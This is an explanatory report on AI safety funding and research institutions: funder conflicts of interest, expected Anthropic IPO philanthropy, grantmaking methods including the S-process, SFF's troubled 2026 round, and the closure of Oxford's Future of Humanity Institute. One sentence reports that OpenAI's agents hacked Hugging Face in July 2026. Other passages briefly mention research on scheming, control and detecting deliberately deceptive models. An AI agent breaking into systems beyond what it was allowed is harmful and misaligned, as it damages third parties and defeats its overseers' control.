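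Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the charge. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He also said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others involved in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That rivalry can matter when an AI company needs outside investigators. After OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient, whose main donors have no stake in OpenAI but had invested in its closest competitor. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but it shows how hard it is to find a reviewer without such ties.

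Tallinn's choices as a donor are some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that he gives mainly to protect his investment in Anthropic. He wants the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support causes such as speed limits on AI development, stricter liability laws and off-switches, which a donor with that motive would be unlikely to fund.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest of any large funder. Most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, an OpenAI co-founder leads the team that makes its safety grants, and some of those grants may go to people who study OpenAI's models. Until the foundation publishes its grants, outsiders can't tell whether it supports researchers who criticise the company.

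Astralis avoids this by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. It also says no single donor dominates its funding. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors in AI companies, so the rule may not exclude a donor like Tallinn. The rule does exclude what could soon be the field's largest source of new money.

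### The expected wave of AI wealth

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge was worth about $38 billion in February. Together, the funders in Manifund's table expect to give less than 2% of the new figure in 2026. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are also newly rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

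Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger calculated that if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend about $40 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

How much of this will go to safety research is very uncertain. Daniela Amodei has talked about disease research and shared prosperity. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation price, into a Public Benefit Fund, but the example it gave of the fund's work was easing AI's effects on jobs. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* reported that the fund will be a wholly owned Anthropic company, not a nonprofit, and may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations. Phil Buchanan,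 who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that he was hopeful but wouldn't get too excited before seeing evidence.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff would create a new kind of conflict of interest. The company's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, has pointed out that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could still be afraid of upsetting these donors.

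Donors' beliefs could have a similar effect. Karnofsky argues for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and he may be right that companies are more likely to adopt them. But donors who share this view will probably give little to groups that want development to stop. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to receive very little of the Anthropic money.

The Next Web raised the broader objection in September that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. A crash in AI stocks would hit all three at once. It might also slow AI development, which would make the loss less serious, but nonprofits that had hired staff because of promised gifts would still have to pay them.

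Some organisations lost grants they were counting on from Sam Bankman-Fried when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and was one of the first to write about the coming Anthropic donations, thinks the risk is smaller with Anthropic donations. Because the company's employees earned their shares legitimately, he reasons, charities should not have to return money they have already received, even if the share price collapses.

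Berger doesn't expect Coefficient to dominate once the new donors arrive, and says there is "a great deal of room" for other organisations and approaches. But Coefficient is well placed to advise those donors because it has built a team to do so. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of their money won't reach researchers before then.

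## How do funders decide which projects to support?

AI safety funders choose projects in five main ways. Some employ staff to find and investigate candidates, some publish requests for proposals, and some give chosen individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. Others take short applications for small grants and answer within days. In the fifth method, the S-process, several evaluators estimate the value of funding each project as numbers, and software uses these to divide the money. Decisions take from a few days to five months, and there is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better choices than the others.

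### Staff investigations

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grants through their own research. In 2026 it reduced sign-off on a typical grant to the investigator and one colleague, shortened its investigations, and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. It approved a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

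Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, so Coefficient didn't need to spend long assessing his mathematical ability. It is harder to judge whether he can build an institute and persuade other leading mathematicians to join it, and I doubt Coefficient learned much about that in 12 days. But this was only an initial grant, which limits the damage if he can't.

Coefficient's staff also encourage organisations they trust to ask for more money. Epoch AI's renewal, for example, is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. The staff member who suggests a bigger plan may also investigate it, so a colleague's approval matters more than it used to.

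The main problem for applicants is getting noticed. Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but doesn't answer most of them, so a newcomer who knows nobody at these funders has little chance.

Some people in the field also doubt that full-time grantmakers judge projects well. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, told Chen that full-time grantmakers suffer from not doing the work themselves. Habryka isn't a neutral critic, because he has built a rival system.

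### Requests for proposals

In a request for proposals, a funder publicly describes the work it wants and anyone eligible can apply, including people the funder doesn't know. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a typical example. Astralis and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The funders expected the first form to take under an hour, and promised a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

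Funders don't always keep to their timetables. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences was due to decide two of its 2026 calls in the summer. It had not publicly named any winners by November, though it may have told some applicants privately.

A funder also can't request a project it hasn't thought of. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, argues that open applications find projects nobody would have thought to request. Coefficient's newest call, Project Tailwind, lists organisations that Coefficient would like someone to found, but also invites founders with other ideas for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated.

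### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgement. Manifund has run a regranting programme every year since 2023, and in 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. The regrantors work part-time, and many of the best have been employees of AI companies. An applicant posts a public proposal or talks to a regrantor, and the money can arrive within days.

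The programme's best-known grant went to Timaeus, a new research organisation. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it its first $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund (2026) calculates that if the $143,000 had bought a share of Timaeus, the share would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost.

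This is some evidence that the regrantors spotted a good team early. But the calculation measures how much money Timaeus and its partner later raised, which reflects Coefficient's opinion of them more than the results of their research. Manifund also chose the example after they had raised the money, in a post asking for donations. Manifund argues that a few big successes can justify a whole programme, which is reasonable when most early grants achieve little. To show that regranting works better than other methods, it would still have to do the same calculation for other funders' early grants.

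Some of the other successes on Manifund's list are weaker evidence. Regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but only after larger funders had given it $2 million.

The weakness of regranting is that one person decides. Manifund values regrantors partly for their personal contacts. Someone who knows an applicant well can judge their ability better than a stranger could, but may also find it harder to turn them down. Manifund's main safeguard is to make proposals and grants public.

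### Small, fast grants

BlueDot Impact, the training provider, began making grants at scale in 2026. The form for its smallest grants, of up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot answers in five days on average. People who want up to $200,000 to start a project fill in a 45-minute form and wait about four weeks for an answer. BlueDot also runs a programme for people changing careers. Excluding the new-project programme, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November, an average of about $7,200 each.

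Nobody can investigate four applications a day in much depth, but for grants this small, a thorough investigation could cost more than it saved. BlueDot risks funding many projects that achieve little.

The website grantmaking.ai, which operates under Manifund, ran a more competitive grant round in the summer of 2026, offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, three named reviewers would read the applications and aim to decide by 28 July, about two weeks after the priority deadline. To reward public comments on the proposals, the site also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

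The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6%, with an average grant of about $30,300. The reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, at least 58 of which got nothing. Funding all 91 at the average size would have cost nearly $2.8 million.

Other open rounds are just as selective. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant round that isn't limited to AI, which funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that some good ideas were turned down because the evaluators couldn't examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them. Applicants can therefore infer very little about the quality of their project from a rejection in a round like this.

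### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves slope downwards because an organisation normally spends its first money on what it needs most. The software gives each dollar to whichever applicant can do the most good with it, until the budget runs out.

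Suppose one evaluator is assessing three applicants, A, B and C. The evaluator thinks the first dollar is worth 10 points to A, 8 to B and 4 to C. As each applicant receives more money, the value of the next dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount in the third column.

| Applicant | Value of first dollar | Value reaches zero at | Grant from $150,000 | Grant from $220,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
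| A | 10 | $100,000 | $57,143 | $70,000 |
| B | 8 | $200,000 | $92,857 | $125,000 |
| C | 4 | $100,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Value of the next dollar to A and B | | | 4.29 | 3 |

The first $20,000 goes to A alone, which brings the value of A's next dollar down to 8. The software then funds A and B together. B's curve falls more slowly, so B gets $2.50 for every dollar that goes to A. When the value of the next dollar reaches 4 for both, A has $60,000, B has $100,000, and C starts to receive money.

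So C gets money only if the budget is more than $160,000, and with $150,000 it gets nothing. With $220,000, the process stops when the next dollar is worth 3 points to each of the three applicants. If it were worth more to one of them, moving a dollar to that applicant from another would do more good.

A real round has several evaluators, and the funder draws similar curves to show how much money it wants to entrust to each. The software combines the two sets of curves, so the funder can see which grants an extra million dollars would produce before deciding whether to give it.

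Evaluators often want to fund the same applicant. When they do, Lightcone Commons, Habryka's joint fund, splits the amount they would both give in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator has $200,000 and would give an applicant up to $60,000, while another has $100,000 and would give up to $90,000. They split the first $60,000 two to one, so the first evaluator pays $40,000 and the second pays $20,000. The second then pays the remaining $30,000 alone. The applicant receives $90,000, and the first evaluator can spend the other $20,000 they were willing to give on other projects.

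This rule gives evaluators a reason to cheat. If the first evaluator pretended not to like A, the second would pay the full $90,000 and the first would save another $40,000. Habryka answers that the funder decides last, so a funder who reads the evaluators' reasoning and suspects one of them of cheating can give that evaluator less money, or none.

The S-process also favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. In 2025, for example, the fund recommended $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode AI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $504,000 of this came from the three evaluators on its "Freedom Track" and only $12,000 from the six on its Main Track. A committee deciding by majority vote would probably have turned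 Encode down.

To balance this, SFF adds a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. It accounted for 10% of the recommended money in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

### What went wrong in SFF's 2026 round

SFF published the recommendations from its 2026 main round on 30 September, more than five months after applications closed on 22 April. To shorten the wait, around 40 "speculators", each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, can approve faster grants. They approved over $8 million in April and May. An applicant needs one of these grants to be sure of a place in the main round, even if it doesn't need money urgently.

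An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) criticised its process in *SFF is very suboptimal*, and estimated that past grants had probably delivered over half the value that a better system could have got from the same budget. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The applications were so long that the evaluator thinks they read none in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries.

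Some evaluators' curves also didn't match their beliefs. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the critic objected. The S-process can be no better than these curves, which most evaluators had never drawn before.

A staff member at Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, corrected several points. For example, evaluators had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. The staff member also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. This argument has some merit, but a long form also puts off good applicants who are busy.

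In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) was more positive about SFF after four rounds as an evaluator, but he agreed with the specific criticisms and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications.

A more serious dispute was over who could receive money. According to Habryka, SFF blocked the fast grants that about 25 advocacy organisations had expected, delaying somewhere between $3 million and $10 million. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to handle some grants that the evaluators recommended. It says it won't work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

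The evaluators and funders had less control than the mathematics alone would give them. Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) states that the company can object to a grant and refuse to handle it. For disputed cases, the company now consults nine outside organisations, whose opinions aren't binding. It has named four, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received funding recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. They know the field well, but they may be commenting on competitors for the same money.

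On 3 October SFF withdrew the recommendation it had made three days earlier for the independent researcher John Wentworth. It said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The decision had nothing to do with the quality of his research. He kept a fast grant that SFF had already paid, but the funders refused to pay the rest. Even a published recommendation, then, does not guarantee that an applicant will receive the money.

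The final amounts were also hard to predict. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track recommended $31.22 million. Evaluators' budgets aren't settled until the funders make their final choices, so even they can't tell applicants what to expect.

### Lightcone Commons and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Lightcone Commons keeps the S-process but changes many of the rules around it. Applicants can write three of the application's four sections however they like. Evaluators can consider only the proposals on subjects they understand. Selected grantors can pay a project immediately, and the next round reimburses them if it funds the same project. No evaluator or funder can block another's grant, although Lightcone can refuse to send a grant through its own nonprofit.

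Evaluators earn a standard 2% of the money given on their recommendations, so one who directed $5 million would earn $100,000. This should attract people who wouldn't do 50 hours of unpaid reading. But it rewards them for persuading funders to give, whether or not the projects succeed, and an evaluator who thinks most of the applications are poor earns less by saying so. Lightcone's staff also give every application a star rating before the evaluators see it, which could steer attention towards the staff's favourites.

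The first round's recommendations were due to be announced around 23 October. Lightcone had published no results by 1 November, though at least one grantee had reported its award.

Some of the round's money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, mostly to individuals and small new projects. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that it funded 34 of 211 applications in 2020 and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023. Its giving fell sharply after 2024, to $1.2 million in 2025.

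The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Its outgoing head thought this gave them better judgement than full-time grantmakers, but it also meant they had other work to do. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the head explains that the managers now saw better uses for their time and that other funders had moved into the area. Some of the most promising grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, also created legal and reputational risks for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

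About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. The managers chose a new name because they thought the old fund's record reflected their own judgement, which a new team couldn't inherit.

Habryka was a manager of the old fund and the founder of Lightcone. Lightcone waived its fees on the fund's money, but one reader of the announcement replied that the bigger conflict of interest was over who received the grants, since many applicants would be friends or former colleagues. Overlapping roles are a problem across the field. Marcus Abramovitch, for example, backed Timaeus as a regrantor, reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai and leads another of Manifund's funds. An applicant to several funders may therefore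 have the same judges more than once.

### Speed or scrutiny?

| Method | Application | Time to a decision | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's smallest grants | 15 minutes | 5 days on average | Up to $20,000 |
| Coefficient's investigation of Tsimerman's institute | Conversations with staff | 12 days | $10 million |
| BlueDot's grants for new projects | 45 minutes | About 4 weeks | $20,000 to $200,000 |
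| Astralis and Macroscopic's request for proposals | Under an hour | Up to 8 weeks promised | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Four sections | 2 months planned | Varies |
| SFF's 2026 main round | A long form | 5 months | $549,000 on average |

When funders decide slowly, applicants may take more secure jobs, and small organisations may run out of money. Five months is also a long wait in a field where the models change every few months.

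A longer wait doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. An SFF evaluator who spent the expected 30 hours on 200 proposals would have nine minutes for each. Even one who read only the required 50 would have 36 minutes for each, so most of SFF's five months was spent on things other than reading any particular application. Lightcone's approach of letting evaluators specialise should give each proposal more attention in less time.

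The amount of scrutiny a grant gets should depend mostly on how much harm a mistake would do. Five days is plenty for a $7,000 grant. A grant of tens of millions is large enough to justify hearing a second colleague's doubts, especially since a bad decision could also tie up scarce researchers for years. I would worry more about hasty decisions at Coefficient than at BlueDot.

### Does any method pick better projects?

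The funders' own evidence is weak. Manifund's list of successes doesn't show how regranting compares with other funding methods, and the SFF evaluator's estimate of lost value is a guess.

SFF's fast grants allow a rough comparison between quick and slow decisions. In 2025, speculators had already paid $6.74 million to organisations that the full round later recommended. Seven of those organisations had received more than the evaluators then chose for them, by a total of $590,000, or about 9% of the $6.74 million. This suggests that the quick judgements were rarely much too generous.

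However, that sum leaves out organisations that received a fast grant and then no recommendation. There may have been quite a few, since only 88 of the roughly 120 proposals in the round ended with a grant. SFF also assesses speculators' grants afterwards, which gives speculators a reason to guess what the evaluators will like. Even where the two groups agree, they could both be wrong.

A better test would follow the projects that funders rejected as well as the ones they chose. Lightcone is well placed to start one. It imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so different judges have considered many of the same projects. If Lightcone recorded their ratings now and checked in a few years what each project had achieved, with or without a grant, funders could begin to see whose judgement to trust.

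## What do universities contribute, and why did Oxford close an early centre?

Universities offer safety researchers time, students and independence from product launches. But they hire slowly and pay much less than AI companies, and their researchers rarely get access to the strongest models before release. A university centre that wins a grant also needs its host's permission to hire people with it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and much of it remained unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024 and has said almost nothing about why.

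### What a university offers

A tenured professor, whose post the university can end only in exceptional cases, can spend years on a question that no company would pay for. Professors also have doctoral students, who do much of the research. Peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before publication, gives outsiders some reason to trust the results. Peer review mattered in the field's early days, when many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer those doubts.

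A famous university's name is useful too. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute's staff were reluctant to leave Oxford, even after years of conflict with the university, because they valued the association.

Most people at a university centre don't have tenure. The Future of Humanity Institute usually hired researchers for two or three years, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, and it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. These short contracts let its director, Nick Bostrom, take a chance on unusual people. They also meant the faculty could close the institute without firing anyone, by letting the contracts run out.

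Low pay is another problem. An old advert for a *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* at the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre, offered a four-year post at £41,526 to £49,553 a year. Oxford's pay scales have risen since, but they remain far below what AI companies pay.

Work that belongs to no single department is also hard to staff. The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the philosophy faculty, though most of its researchers weren't philosophers. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from other disciplines. The university's preference for people with conventional academic careers also blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while at the institute "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the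 world".

### How the institute grew

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part paid for the institute, which in its first years had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. For the next decade the institute depended on Martin's money, a few private donors and the insurer Amlin. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought this research was useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

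The institute had much more money after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The table shows the main sources that Sandberg lists.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012 to 2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
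| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After *Superintelligence* | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was larger than all the others combined, and the donation behind it was the biggest the philosophy faculty had ever received. The money came with few restrictions, so the institute no longer had to take on projects like Amlin's to pay its staff. The institute started a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, and its meetings were standing room only.

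By then the institute's ideas had spread well beyond Oxford. Several of its researchers gave evidence to the British parliament, and in 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk at the United Nations. The institute's AI governance team began in 2017 and became its largest group. In 2021 the team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

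It's harder to say how much credit the institute deserves for technical progress. Jan Leike worked there before helping to develop the method of learning from human feedback, but he did that work at DeepMind. The institute has a stronger claim to a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which Owain Evans and two of its research scholars helped create and AI companies still use. The institute's biggest contribution was probably to employ people who took AI risk seriously when very few other academic employers would.

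### The freeze and the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that the faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. Ough writes that the hiring freeze began late that year and that the university occasionally allowed exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size and was holding seminars less often.

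The institute then had a public scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, calling it "disgusting". The apology caused further anger, partly because he wrote that whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise.

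Oxford suspended Bostrom, the institute's director, while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. When the institute's staff asked the university about their future, it would discuss this only with him. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

A few months later, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to his desk about his computer.

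### Why did Oxford close it?

Nobody seems to dispute these events. The reasons for them are much less certain, because nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who worked at the institute.

In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" to the field. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, he received the same statement. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson arrived. Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

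Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it didn't have the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had played a part and was told it hadn't, and Oxford hasn't contradicted his account.

Sandberg attributes the closure to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his best-known example, the institute's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Ough (2025) describes a more serious case in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Jan Kulveit had led a Covid forecasting project during the first wave, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

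These examples are specific enough to be credible, and they show that Oxford's procedures got in the way of useful research. They don't establish that the faculty wanted the institute to fail, which some institute staff believed, because a faculty that mostly hires philosophers might handle a request for contract programmers badly without any ill will.

Some of the institute's own people blame its management as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined in 2011 and held a senior administrative post, thinks it made trouble for itself over matters unrelated to its intellectual independence. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that the institute could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process. The administrator was soon working overtime to help it meet deadlines.

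Other complaints were minor but kept accumulating. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bills.

In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. The institute had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which staff said annoyed Oxford.

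Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. He writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. This admission deserves more weight than his complaints about the faculty, since he had little reason to invent failings at his own institute.

Outside critics have looked to the institute's ideas and reputation to explain the closure. Bostrom and several colleagues were transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* places transhumanism and human genetic enhancement in a set of "pernicious ideologies". It also suggests that the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried may have influenced Oxford. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, the movement that Ord helped to found.

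Scandal was probably not the main cause. The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed and Bostrom's email became public, so neither event can have started the decline. The scandals may have made it easier for the faculty to let the contracts expire in 2023, but no public document shows this. The critics could still be right that philosophers at Oxford disliked the institute's ideas. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

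The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute, moved into the same building and shared some of its funders, but went on hiring after the Future of Humanity Institute no longer could. It studied some similar questions, including the long-term future and risks from AI, but published much of its work in philosophy and economics journals. This suggests that the faculty didn't object to the subject or the donors as such, and that the conflict had more to do with how the Future of Humanity Institute worked.

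But the Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, and gave no reason on its website. Open Philanthropy had given it grants totalling about £2.4 million sometime after February 2023, so a lack of money isn't an obvious explanation. If it also closed because of trouble with Oxford, then good relations and conventional publications would seem to protect a centre less than the comparison implies.

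The first closure most likely happened because the working relationship between the institute and the faculty had broken down by 2020, through faults on both sides, and the faculty had the power to end it. To get away from the faculty, senior staff considered leaving the university, joining one of its colleges or transferring to the physics faculty. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the physics plan, but Ough cites no proof. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, when the institute still had most of its people and a lot of unspent money.

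### Centres that lasted

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley fits more easily into its university. Its leader, Stuart Russell, is a computer science professor, and its researchers mostly work on computer science, so a paper that helps the centre also helps its author's academic career. It has remained small, with between 10 and 18 full-time technical researchers in 2025. It started with Open Philanthropy's money, so it was at least as dependent on a single donor as the Oxford institute later became.

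Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012, is closer to the Oxford model because it covers many disciplines and several kinds of catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh left Oxford to become its founding executive director. He was too junior to have Bostrom's freedom, and he answered to a board of senior professors, most of whom worked in other fields and had quite different views. He has said he had to carry out a shared vision on which he was one of many influences. The centre has outlived Bostrom's institute, but this kind of arrangement makes it harder for a director to pursue ideas that the professors find eccentric, as Bostrom could for nearly two decades at Oxford.

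The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, started in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It has more people than the Berkeley centre, but probably only a minority of its work concerns the risks of very advanced AI.

Mila, in Montreal, is much larger than any of these. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded it, and it brings together professors from several universities and more than a thousand researchers. The Canadian and Quebec governments provide much of its money. Safety is a small part of Mila's work, so its safety researchers don't have to justify a whole institute's existence. Even so, Bengio set up a separate nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build a safer kind of AI system.

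The examples of Berkeley and Mila suggest that a safety group is more secure inside a department that already studies AI, but five or six centres are too few to prove it. The Oxford institute would also have struggled to find such a department to host it in 2005, when hardly any computer scientists took its concerns seriously.

### Where academics get compute

Even a supportive university can't give its researchers the resources of a frontier AI company. For computing, they usually rely on their own department's machines, national supercomputers, and credits or gifts from technology companies.

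The largest recent gift is from the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the computing will go to the wider British safety and security research community, with a share for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Researchers will get access through Nvidia's British cloud partners.

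$50 million is about a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research worldwide in 2025. At $3 an hour per advanced AI chip, the money would rent about 1,900 chips continuously for a year. That is enough for serious experiments on large models, though dozens of research groups may have to share the chips.

Nvidia's gift also helps its business, because the researchers will learn to use its chips and its partners will supply the service. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "AI capability and safety must advance together". The named laboratories' work could advance safety, capability or both. BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people, and SOFAIR is exploring new open-source designs and more accessible ways to build AI. Nvidia has reserved the compute for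 safety and security, so how much the pledge helps safety will depend on how strictly whoever allocates the compute applies that rule.

Schmidt Sciences gives academics money on a smaller scale. Its safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent 14 chips for a year and leave nothing for salaries. The foundation also runs AI2050, a fellowship programme for work on making AI beneficial, including work outside safety. Two University of Oxford researchers won places, according to the university's *News listing* for November 2025.

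### How much does limited access hold academics back?

The evidence is indirect, but limited compute clearly hasn't stopped academics from publishing, since people with no known link to a safety organisation now write most of the safety papers at the leading conferences. Much of this work needs only a modest budget. Interpretability, the largest topic, requires access to a model's internal workings, which researchers can get by downloading an open model. For this work, a small open model can be more useful than the strongest commercial one, which outsiders can use only by sending it text and reading the replies.

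The conference study found far fewer papers on scheming and on control than on interpretability. Poor access to very capable models may be keeping academics away from the first two topics, since both concern dangers that matter most in those models. But these topics are also newer, and specialists often publish on them outside conferences, so the paper counts don't show whether poor access explains the difference.

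More chips would help with only part of the problem. With Nvidia's compute, a British academic could train a medium-sized model to deceive its users and then test ways of detecting the deception. But without a company's permission, the academic still couldn't check whether those methods work on the company's unreleased model or read that model's training records.

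## What can independent research organisations do that companies and universities cannot?

Independent research organisations can investigate an AI company without working for it, and they can hire people and change direction faster than a university centre. But those that test frontier models need the companies' permission to access the models before release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on very different terms.

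### How an independent organisation works

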